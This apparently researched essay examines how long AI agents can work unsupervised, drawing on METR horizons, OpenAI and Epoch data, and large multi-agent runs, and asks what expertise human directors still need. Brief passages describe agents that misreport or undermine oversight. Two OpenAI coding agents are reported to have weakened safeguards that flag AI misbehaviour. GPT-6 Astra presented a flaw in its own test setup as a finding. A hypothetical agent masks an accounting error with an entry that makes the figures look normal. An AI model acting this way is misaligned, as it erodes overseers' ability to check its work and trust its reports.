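*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the data don't support the idea that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a job goes on. The evidence so far compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task never changes. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all tasks is then 2.6 hours. On tasks ten times that long, a constant failure rate would imply a success rate of 0.1%, but the rate in this example is 8%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to the original proposal.

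The distinction matters to someone with a particular kind of project. If the failure rate really fell during a job, a long project would have a reasonable chance of success once it was well under way. If some tasks are simply harder for agents than others, the average curve is a poor guide to any one project, and the first thing to find out is whether agents do that kind of project well.

### Ten stages

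Suppose a project has ten stages, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If it does all ten in a row and nobody checks the work until the end, the project succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about once in 1,000 runs.

Now suppose someone can check each stage before the next begins and have the agent redo failed work, with up to five tries per stage. The chance that all five tries fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so each stage succeeds about 97% of the time and all ten succeed with probability 0.97^10, or about 73%. A stage takes about two tries on average, so the whole project averages no more than about twenty. A director who could check only the finished product would need about a thousand complete runs, or ten thousand stages of work, for one success.

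The agent is equally good in both cases, so all the improvement in the second comes from the checks and retries. That improvement depends on the assumptions that the checks are reliable and that failures are independent, meaning that one failed try doesn't make the next more likely to fail.

If the check lets through a fifth of the bad work, the agent can move on from a stage that is wrong. Each try is then right half the time, wrong but accepted a tenth of the time, and rejected otherwise. With up to five tries, a stage ends up right about 82% of the time, and all ten stages are right about 15% of the time. All ten still pass the check in about 90% of projects, so the director doesn't see the errors. Roughly five out of six of those projects contain at least one bad stage.

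Failures also tend to repeat. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and varied only on the rest. If the ten stages resemble those tasks, the chance of success on a first try is still 50%, but a retry helps only with the stages that vary. Even with perfect checks and five tries, the project succeeds about 1.5% of the time, and unlimited tries would raise that to only 1.7%. (Six attempts per task are too few to prove that an agent always fails, so this is somewhat pessimistic.)

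| Ten stages, each with a 50% chance on the first try | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| One try each | 0.1% |
| Up to five tries, perfect checks, independent failures | 73% |
| The same, but the check accepts 5% of bad work | 48% |
| The same, but the check accepts 20% of bad work | 15% |
| Perfect checks, but a third of stages always fail | 1.5% |

If a stage always fails, the director can try a different model, which may have different weaknesses, or split the stage into smaller ones that the agent may always complete. Sometimes a person can do the stage by hand. But the director needs a reliable check to know which stage is stuck. Retries must also be harmless. A wrong message sent to five thousand patients can't be taken back, and the first row of the table applies to any project that allows only one attempt.

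This explains some results that seem to contradict the measured horizons. In early 2026, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run) and ported a large game. These tasks would have taken people weeks or months, while METR was measuring horizons in hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, notes that the results were imperfect but better than most people expected. All the projects had very precise specifications. An agent writing a compiler can test it on programs whose correct output is already known, see which ones fail, and keep working. Programmers call such a source of right answers a test oracle. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, an engineer's commentary on METR's first paper, treats whether an oracle exists as the most important question about any month-long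 task. It predicts that within five years, some model will succeed half the time at the tasks that have one.

### How solid the numbers are

Statisticians have also questioned the horizon because METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory. This method comes from exam design and uses candidates' right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

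Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. The objection applies less to recent growth, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and Fithian found the relationship close to a straight line outside the flat stretch. Fithian keeps the measure but offers better estimates of it, and recommends checking diagnostic plots alongside it, especially when someone adds longer tasks.

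The human times are another weak point. METR treats the average successful time as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts and leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included these uncertainties in the horizon estimates. Counting the failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than it appears from the successful times alone. If the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between testers, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

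The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because multiplying all horizons by the same number raises or lowers the trend without changing how fast it doubles. ErnestScribbler describes one error that could change the doubling time: if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should. Testing this requires data that METR has not released. The speed of progress on this kind of task is therefore fairly secure, and the estimated horizon at any given time is accurate to within about a factor of two.

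### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Neither reanalysis addresses the more basic complaint that the tasks are too tidy. METR agrees that they are tidier than most paid work, and that agents do markedly worse when a person judges the whole result than when software checks part of it. In its first study, METR rated how messy each task was, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this figure should have been the headline. Those models are long out of date, but companies have begun to publish success rates on their own work, and these are lower than you would expect from METR's chart.

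OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These attempts are well funded, with the heaviest users running up $23,000 a day in agent costs, so a lack of computing power is probably not the main reason for the failures.

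METR's time-horizon page warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean eight hours of a professional's day-to-day work. An OpenAI researcher who needs three hours for a task already knows the code, the colleagues and the earlier experiments. A freelance contractor without that knowledge might need days, and METR measures task length by the contractor's time. This difference makes OpenAI's results compatible with METR's, but it also means that METR's number overstates how much of an experienced employee's work an agent can take over.

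The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks the discrepancy is too large to accept. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model to estimate how long a real task can be if the agent is to succeed 80% of the time. By Faisal's account, the estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam then estimated the task lengths that METR's chart would imply for the same models, and they were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam adds that the gap is growing and that people who forecast from benchmarks should switch to data from real use.

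Naam's essay answers three objections. The first is that the comparison doesn't use METR's measurements directly, but converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR-style horizons. The objection is fair, but the conversion probably accounts for little of the gap. If a model has a 50% horizon of a work week and the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon is about seven hours, close to what Naam's conversion implies.

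The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but some real assignments can't be completed as written by anyone, because the data are missing or the idea was wrong. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it has to succeed on all the others. An 80% horizon on real work therefore depends partly on how many of the assignments can be done.

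The choice of 80% also makes the gap look larger. If OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of tasks that take about three hours, their 50% horizon is roughly two and a half hours by either formula. A work week is about fifteen times longer. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% widens the gap, because agents seem to fail often even on short real tasks. Given the same 46%, the 80% horizon would be 52 minutes with a constant failure rate and 22 minutes with a *k* of 0.6. Naam's lower figure suggests that real work is even less predictable than METR's tasks, which is the more worrying part of the finding for a director who can't tell the failures from the successes.

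The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders cannot test this because Anthropic has not published comparable data, an omission Naam criticises.

Even with these corrections, a gap of around fifteenfold is too large to ignore, and Naam appears to be right that real-work horizons have grown more slowly. A rise from 23% to 46% on three-hour tasks between March and October implies that the horizon doubled every 4.5 to 7.5 months, depending on the formula, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The estimate is rough, because staff may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Other evidence from real work is also less favourable than the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

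The horizon that applies to a project depends on how much of the project resembles METR's tasks. A director who wants a new program to reproduce the behaviour of an old one has a precise goal and can test every part against the original, so the work-week figure is a reasonable guide. Moving five clinics onto a shared booking system involves undocumented habits, old records and staff who disagree about what they want, so a few hours is a safer guess for how much work an agent can do before someone who understands the clinics has to check it.

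## One person directing many agents: speed, price and supervision

A director can start a hundred agents almost as easily as one, with no hiring or introductions, so agents may be able to substitute for a team even if each can work for only a few hours before someone has to check it. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on a single mathematics problem at once. How far this helps with other projects depends on whether the work can be divided and on who or what checks the results.

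### Dividing the work

Usually, a lead agent breaks the goal into pieces and starts a subagent for each. The subagents work in parallel, another agent checks their results, and the lead agent merges them. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude Science uses this design, with a coordinating agent that starts specialist subagents and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations before the user gets the result.

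The lead agent is optional. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote one of the compilers mentioned earlier with nobody coordinating them. Each agent had its own copy of the code and chose its own tasks. Most picked whatever looked like the next obvious problem. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software that tracked changes made the second one choose again. When an agent finished, it merged its work into the shared version and deleted its file, and a new agent took its place.

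This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because every agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which is one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra agents didn't help. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random few with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in those few files, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files.

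Amdahl's law applies to time as it does to cost, and extra agents can't shorten the work that has to be done in sequence. If a tenth of the job is sequential, 16 agents finish it 6.4 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 finish it just under 10 times as fast. For the clinics' booking service, agents could write the calendar, the reminder messages and the login page at the same time, but only after a person or an agent had decided how the service stores appointments, and testing the whole service would have to wait until all the pieces existed.

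Searches are much easier to divide among agents, because only one agent has to succeed. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the answer, and the chances are independent, 1,000 agents find it 63% of the time and 10,000 agents almost always do. The ten-stage project that succeeds once in a thousand unattended runs is also more feasible if a director can afford to start all thousand runs at once. In both cases, the director needs an easy way to recognise a success among the failures, and the agents must not all fail for the same reason.

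### Three large runs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, one of which was whether these equations can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can, in which a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest makes the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1, staff set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. They gave some groups of agents versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to prove and other groups versions to disprove. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids with no viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other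 problems and gave them the new solution to build on. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them among the groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

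OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that companies use to price AI text) on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, not counting the text the agents read. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denies.

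Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a much smaller search, in which about 950 agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind gene editing. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, and Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that they may turn out to have no use.

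The compiler was the smallest of the three runs and has the clearest price. It took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session and 20 cents for each of its 100,000 lines. It can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces are slower than those from GCC with all optimisations switched off, and it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini judges that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler alone, and a smaller fraction of what a team would have cost.

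| Run | Agents at once | Elapsed time | Agent time, in eight-hour days, if all ran throughout | What can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 110,000 | Lean |
| DNA search | About 950 | 21 hours | 2,500 | Laboratory experiments |
| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | 670 | Test suites and GCC |

An agent's day is not equivalent to a person's, and many of these days went into ideas that led nowhere. Still, 110,000 working days is about 440 years of work for one person. Agents make it possible to buy that much work for a few days, whereas no employer could recruit 10,000 mathematicians for so short a time.

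All three runs had well-funded expert directors. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, on a model that the public could not use. Those mathematicians knew that the viscosity-free result made Navier–Stokes the best bet. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because agents with a slightly wrong test will solve the wrong problem. When the agents began breaking old features each time they added a new one, Carlini built a system to prevent it. A clinic manager with $20,000 could have bought the same agent time but would probably have been stuck at Linux, with 16 agents undoing each other's work. The runs are good evidence that a few skilled people can direct work on this scale, but they provide hardly any evidence about novices.

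They are also successes that companies chose to publicise. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one, though it moved agents off the others before those agents had a full chance to solve them.

### What the work costs

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at the prices outside developers pay. That was 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median was about $600 in mid-August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds the same pace in the company's data. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's own cost of running the agents is not public. It is presumably lower.

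Researchers were using more agents, and probably more expensive ones. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the average running time in the October report was 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. OpenAI's figure for August was 3.1. Running time therefore less than doubled while median spending quadrupled, which suggests that the price of an hour of agent time roughly doubled. The comparison is inexact because it mixes an average with a median, but OpenAI does list a shift to more expensive models among the reasons for the increase.

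At $120 an hour, a rate Ord uses for a software engineer, $2,400 would pay for 20 hours of human work. OpenAI's researchers seem to think the agents are worth it. Asked hypothetically in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

Whether agents save money on a given job depends on how often they finish it. Suppose one attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *r*, it succeeds with probability *p*, and a person would charge *H* to do the job. If the person has to do the job after a failed attempt, the expected cost is *a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*. This is less than *H* only when

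*a* + *r* < *pH*

Retrying until the agent succeeds gives the same condition, provided the attempts are independent.

A three-hour research task costs $360 (*H*) when a person does it at $120 an hour. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks of about that length unaided, so the expected saving on human work (*pH*) is $166. If checking takes 28% as long as the task itself, as it did for experts in GDPval, it costs $101 (*r*). Using an agent therefore saves money on average if the attempt costs less than $65. At $10, the price of the average compiler session, an attempt would cut the expected cost of the task from $360 to $305.

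The result depends heavily on the kind of work. At the 79% success rate that OpenAI reports for monitoring training runs, an attempt could cost up to $184 and still break even. At the 25% rate for inference code, using an agent would lose money even if the agent were free, because *pH* is $90 and the check alone costs $101. These two rates also cover tasks of other lengths, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. If software can do the checking for almost nothing, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time is worth using at any price under $18 an attempt. This is a large part of why 2,000 sessions on a compiler made sense. For most other work, the cost of human review matters more than the price of the agent.

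### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

Agents can now do longer tasks, perhaps partly because people spend more on each one. Ord made this argument in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that plots the time horizon of several models against the money spent per task. Ord divides the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the hours a human would need for it, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a human wage.

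Each model is cheapest per hour at a certain task length, where rates ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond that length, each extra dollar buys less. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour near the limit of its ability. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 reached $350 an hour, almost three times the engineer's rate, for work that fails half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. If this continued, METR's trend would show what agents can do at any price, which Ord compares to the performance of Formula 1 cars, and affordable use would fall further behind it.

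Ord calls the evidence moderate. It covers only a handful of models, and METR had estimated the prices of the most expensive ones from those of o1, an older model, so the true costs could be several times lower. The hourly rates are also likely to be too high because of how they are calculated. The chart caps what a model may spend on any one task. A model can raise its 50% horizon to two hours by solving some tasks that take people much longer, and the cap has to be high enough to cover those. Dividing that cap by two hours therefore treats the cost of a far longer task as the cost of a two-hour one. This alone doesn't settle whether the rates are rising.

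Even if the rates are rising, the extra cost may be worth paying. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubts that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. That seems right, because two agents that each build half a booking service, with nothing to join the halves, have produced very little of value to the clinics.

The stronger reply is that prices fall. Ord's argument concerns what a new ability costs when it first appears, and the essay predicts that the price will come down after a wait. If the price of a given level of ability halved every six months (an illustrative assumption), the $6.5 million Navier–Stokes run would cost about $400,000 after two years and $25,000 after four. Open-weight models also push prices down, because any company with suitable computers can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than the computing costs.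 Ten thousand agents would still need a great deal of hardware. But a director who can't afford today's best agents can often afford them later, so high prices mostly delay the spread of an ability.

### How many agents one person can supervise

In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents. OpenAI's count includes subagents, so some of them may have been talking to only one agent, which had started the others.

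If each agent works for *T* minutes and then needs *m* minutes of a person's attention for review and a new task, one person can keep 1 + *T*/*m* agents busy. For example, one person can direct seven agents that each work for two hours and then need 20 minutes of attention.

Faster agents lower this number. Suppose an agent does a three-hour task in 30 minutes and the review takes 50 minutes, again 28% of the human time. The director can't keep even two agents busy. In an eight-hour day of reviewing, the director gets through nine or ten results, of which 46% are good. That is about 13 hours' worth of finished work, a useful gain, but adding more agents would only lengthen the review queue.

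The large runs got past this limit because people did not read most of the work. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, and reading each for ten seconds would take one person nearly four years of full-time work. The staff instead had Codex condense the ideas and Lean check the proof. Carlini relied on test suites for most of his checking. One person can direct thousands of agents if software can check their work, but perhaps a handful if checking it takes human judgement.

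Agents need less supervision than they did. At OpenAI, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks they complete with no human help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, though researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Agents have also reduced the need for help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but by September attendance had fallen so far that one team had stopped. Agents still make few of the decisions about what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what they write.

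A director can also stop reviewing the agents' work. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to find security flaws, finished the compiler project uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves. When tests pass, it is easy to assume that the job is done. Mistakes can spread quickly through unreviewed work, as they did in OpenAI's mathematics. The company released a large set of AI-produced results on October 6 and revised fourteen manuscripts the next day. It also withdrew three others that day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Sometimes agents damage the checks themselves. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

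A second agent reviewing the work can catch slips, but it is likely to miss whatever both agents misunderstand, so someone still has to notice when a design is wrong. Chris Lattner, who has built several major compilers, reviewed the agents' compiler and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the review, AI automates writing code, which makes designing it and maintaining it over the long term more important.

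The attention limit is weakest for directors who don't mind mistakes. Someone who sends scam messages can run as many agents as the budget allows and ignore the ones that fail. The clinic manager, who does mind mistakes, could buy fifty attempts at the booking service for $500, at $10 a session. All fifty might take bookings correctly in a quick trial, but the manager would have no way to tell which of them kept patient records private.

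## What the person in charge still has to know

The clinic manager with fifty booking services has all the programming anyone could want and still can't safely open the service to patients. What is missing is a different part of expertise. An expert has several abilities that usually come together because people learn them together, but agents supply some of them far better than others. It helps to separate five:

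1. Knowing what to ask for. A booking service needs a rule about who may see patients' records, and somebody has to think of it.
2. Choosing between approaches. The clinics could share one calendar or keep five that exchange updates, and each option causes different trouble later.
3. Performing the steps, such as writing the code and installing it.
4. Judging the result, which means telling good work from work that only looks good.
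5. Recovering from failure. When patients complain of double bookings, someone has to find the cause and decide whether to repair the service or start again.

Expertise still matters when programmers write little code themselves. *Vibe coding* (2025) analysed videos of programmers building software mainly by describing it to a model. The programmers drew on debugging, software design, a sense of what models get wrong, and skill at turning goals into features. All of them were already experts, so the videos can't show which of these abilities a novice could do without.

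Agents supply the third ability most fully, at least for work on a computer, and a good deal of the second. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Scientists seem to divide the work in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI for proposals when exploring broad directions, but they typically brought their own idea when developing a specific research question and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

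An agent can often recover from a failure that produces an error message. If nothing looks wrong, recovery can't start until someone judges the result to be bad, so the fifth ability depends on the fourth. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a famously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also gave confident explanations of the rhythm of poems that ignored what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had caught none of them itself, even with critic agents checking every word.

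### An accountant and a non-accountant

Suppose an accountant and someone who has never kept books direct identical agents to build accounting systems for two similar boiler repair companies. Neither of them can program. On December 1, each company sells 100 one-year service plans for $1,200 each and receives $120,000 in its bank account.

By the end of December, the company has earned only one month of that money. Under standard accounting, the system should record $10,000 as income and the other $110,000 as a liability, because the company still owes its customers eleven months of service. A faulty system records the whole $120,000 as income. The books balance either way, since $120,000 of cash is matched by $120,000 of other entries, so if the agents mainly check that the books balance, that check won't catch the error.

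| Ability | What the agents supply | What the accountant adds | What the non-accountant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to ask for | The usual features, and some questions about the business | Mentions the service plans at the start | Mentions them if an agent asks |
| Choosing between approaches | The options and a recommendation | Checks the recommendation against the company's taxes and loans | Accepts the recommendation |
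| Performing the steps | All the code | Nothing | Nothing |
| Judging the result | Tests of whatever somebody thought to specify | Enters twenty awkward transactions with known answers | Sees that the totals agree |
| Recovering from failure | A repair, once somebody has found the fault | Points out that December's income includes unearned money | Notices that later months look poor |

A current model can almost certainly state the rule about unearned income. But if the bank statement describes a payment only as "plan", the model can't infer that the plans last a year. A good agent would ask whether any customers pay in advance. The non-accountant can answer that easily, and then both companies get the right system. Agents can therefore provide much of the first ability by interviewing the director.

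The non-accountant can't tell whether the agent has asked everything it should. If it missed this question, the owner would see a record December, pay out bonuses, and have already spent the money with eleven months of repairs still to do. If told that the new year's profits look too low, the agent might find the cause, or it might add an entry that makes the figures look normal, and the non-accountant would probably accept either.

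The accountant is not an expert in code either, and could easily miss a security hole. But the accountant can use transactions with known answers to test the part that matters most to the company. The non-accountant could get the same check by hiring an accountant for three hours, which would cost $300 at the $100 an hour assumed for the booking service. A director may need an expert only briefly, provided they can show the project to an outsider and realise they need the check.

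In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Code to rebuild the website of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent quickly produced a working site with graphs, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's. A non-economist could have found the fault by entering the same numbers into both sites. Without an original to compare against, only someone who understood the model would have known that the graphs were wrong.

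### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI has since expanded that exercise into a regular test of whether models can do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. These covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over.

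In the November round, Hong found that none of the six models, which included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a problem for a non-expert who hopes to have a second model judge the results.

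An example from October shows how convincing a failure can look. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably suspect the setup, but a novice would more likely see a clear, interesting result.

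The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. Similarly, in METR's tests of judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

These are the standards of one organisation that cares a lot about research and design, and many customers would accept less. The test also leaves out the director, who could have asked for corrections. It therefore measures how much work is left for a person, which an expert might finish in an hour, but not how a novice would have done. The remaining work is also shrinking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

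Agents also score low but are improving fast on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when the benchmark came out, the best agent's work was at least as good as the human freelancer's on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the best agent, with a newer model and a stronger scaffold, reached 15.8%.

### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

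The same AI agent can let novices do things they couldn't do before and let experts do more or take on harder things. So people who say AI makes everyone an expert are often looking at the same tool as people who say it makes experts more powerful.

Making experts more productive and enabling non-experts to do the same work can have the same effect on output but very different effects on the number of capable people. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 10 million adults can build a certain kind of computer system. If agents make each of them ten times as productive, the country gets ten times as many systems but still has only 10,000 people who can build one. If agents instead let one in ten of the other adults build one, the number of capable people rises to about a million. The difference matters little to a clinic that needs a booking service, but a great deal to anyone worried about who might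 build something dangerous.

An in-between case may be the most common. Suppose a project needs five specialisms, each of which one adult in a thousand has, independently of the others. The chance that one person has all five is one in 10¹⁵, so in practice the project needs a team. If agents can supply any four of the five, anyone with at least one specialism can do the project alone. In the same country, that raises the number of people who can do it alone from zero to about 50,000. All of them are already experts in part of the work, so the agents haven't enabled any complete novices to do it. The accountant who can't program is one of these partial experts, and so are many of the non-programmers who now build software for their own jobs.

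How far the ceiling rises depends on the work that agents don't speed up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated this for Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the simplest version of the model,

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the growth in code, *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and *U* is the growth in everything they produce. If *M* is 8 and *β* is a half, *U* is about 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of the job at all. If the extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, then even infinitely fast coding could only double the total.

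The estimate depends on how useful each line of code is. Kwa's rough central guess, from older data, is that AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, in which case the formula gives a gain of about 2.1 times. Some of the new code may also be for things nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on a gain of around 2.5 times and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

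### Trials with people who already know the subject

The best recent trial of experts found a smaller gain. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave a random 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

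Free access increased AI use by less than one might expect. In the group that received it, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking whether results hold up under different assumptions. Since many in the control group used AI anyway, and most of those with free access didn't use it for these steps, the trial probably understates the effect of regular use. Six months is also a short time to produce a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if agents mostly reduced the work needed to perform the steps. Researchers who had chosen to adopt agents before the trial did produce more research, and an AI grader rated it higher, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

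Scientists in other fields also say that the difficulty has moved to later stages. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 of them, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

Trials that compare AI with no AI have become hard to run. METR's first trial found that the tools of early 2025 made experienced developers about 20% slower on their own projects, although they believed they had been about 20% faster. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost the people who gained most. METR had also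 cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

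The pilot can't show how much agents help novices. Its 1.8 ratio compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working alone, or whether less skilled people gain more. The task also makes one of the five abilities almost unnecessary, because anyone can read how long a script takes to run. But the design would suit a study of novices well. METR could give the same task and the same two models to researchers and to people who had never trained a model, and see whether the better model narrows the gap between them. The pilot does suggest that such studies go out of date quickly, since a newer model nearly halved the human time needed.

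### Novices and experts with the same tools

In the largest comparison of non-programmers with programmers, based on Claude Code's usage records, the two groups' rates of verified success were only five percentage points apart. But people picked their own tasks, and the non-programmers may well have picked easier ones. Tests can also pass when the person has asked for the wrong thing.

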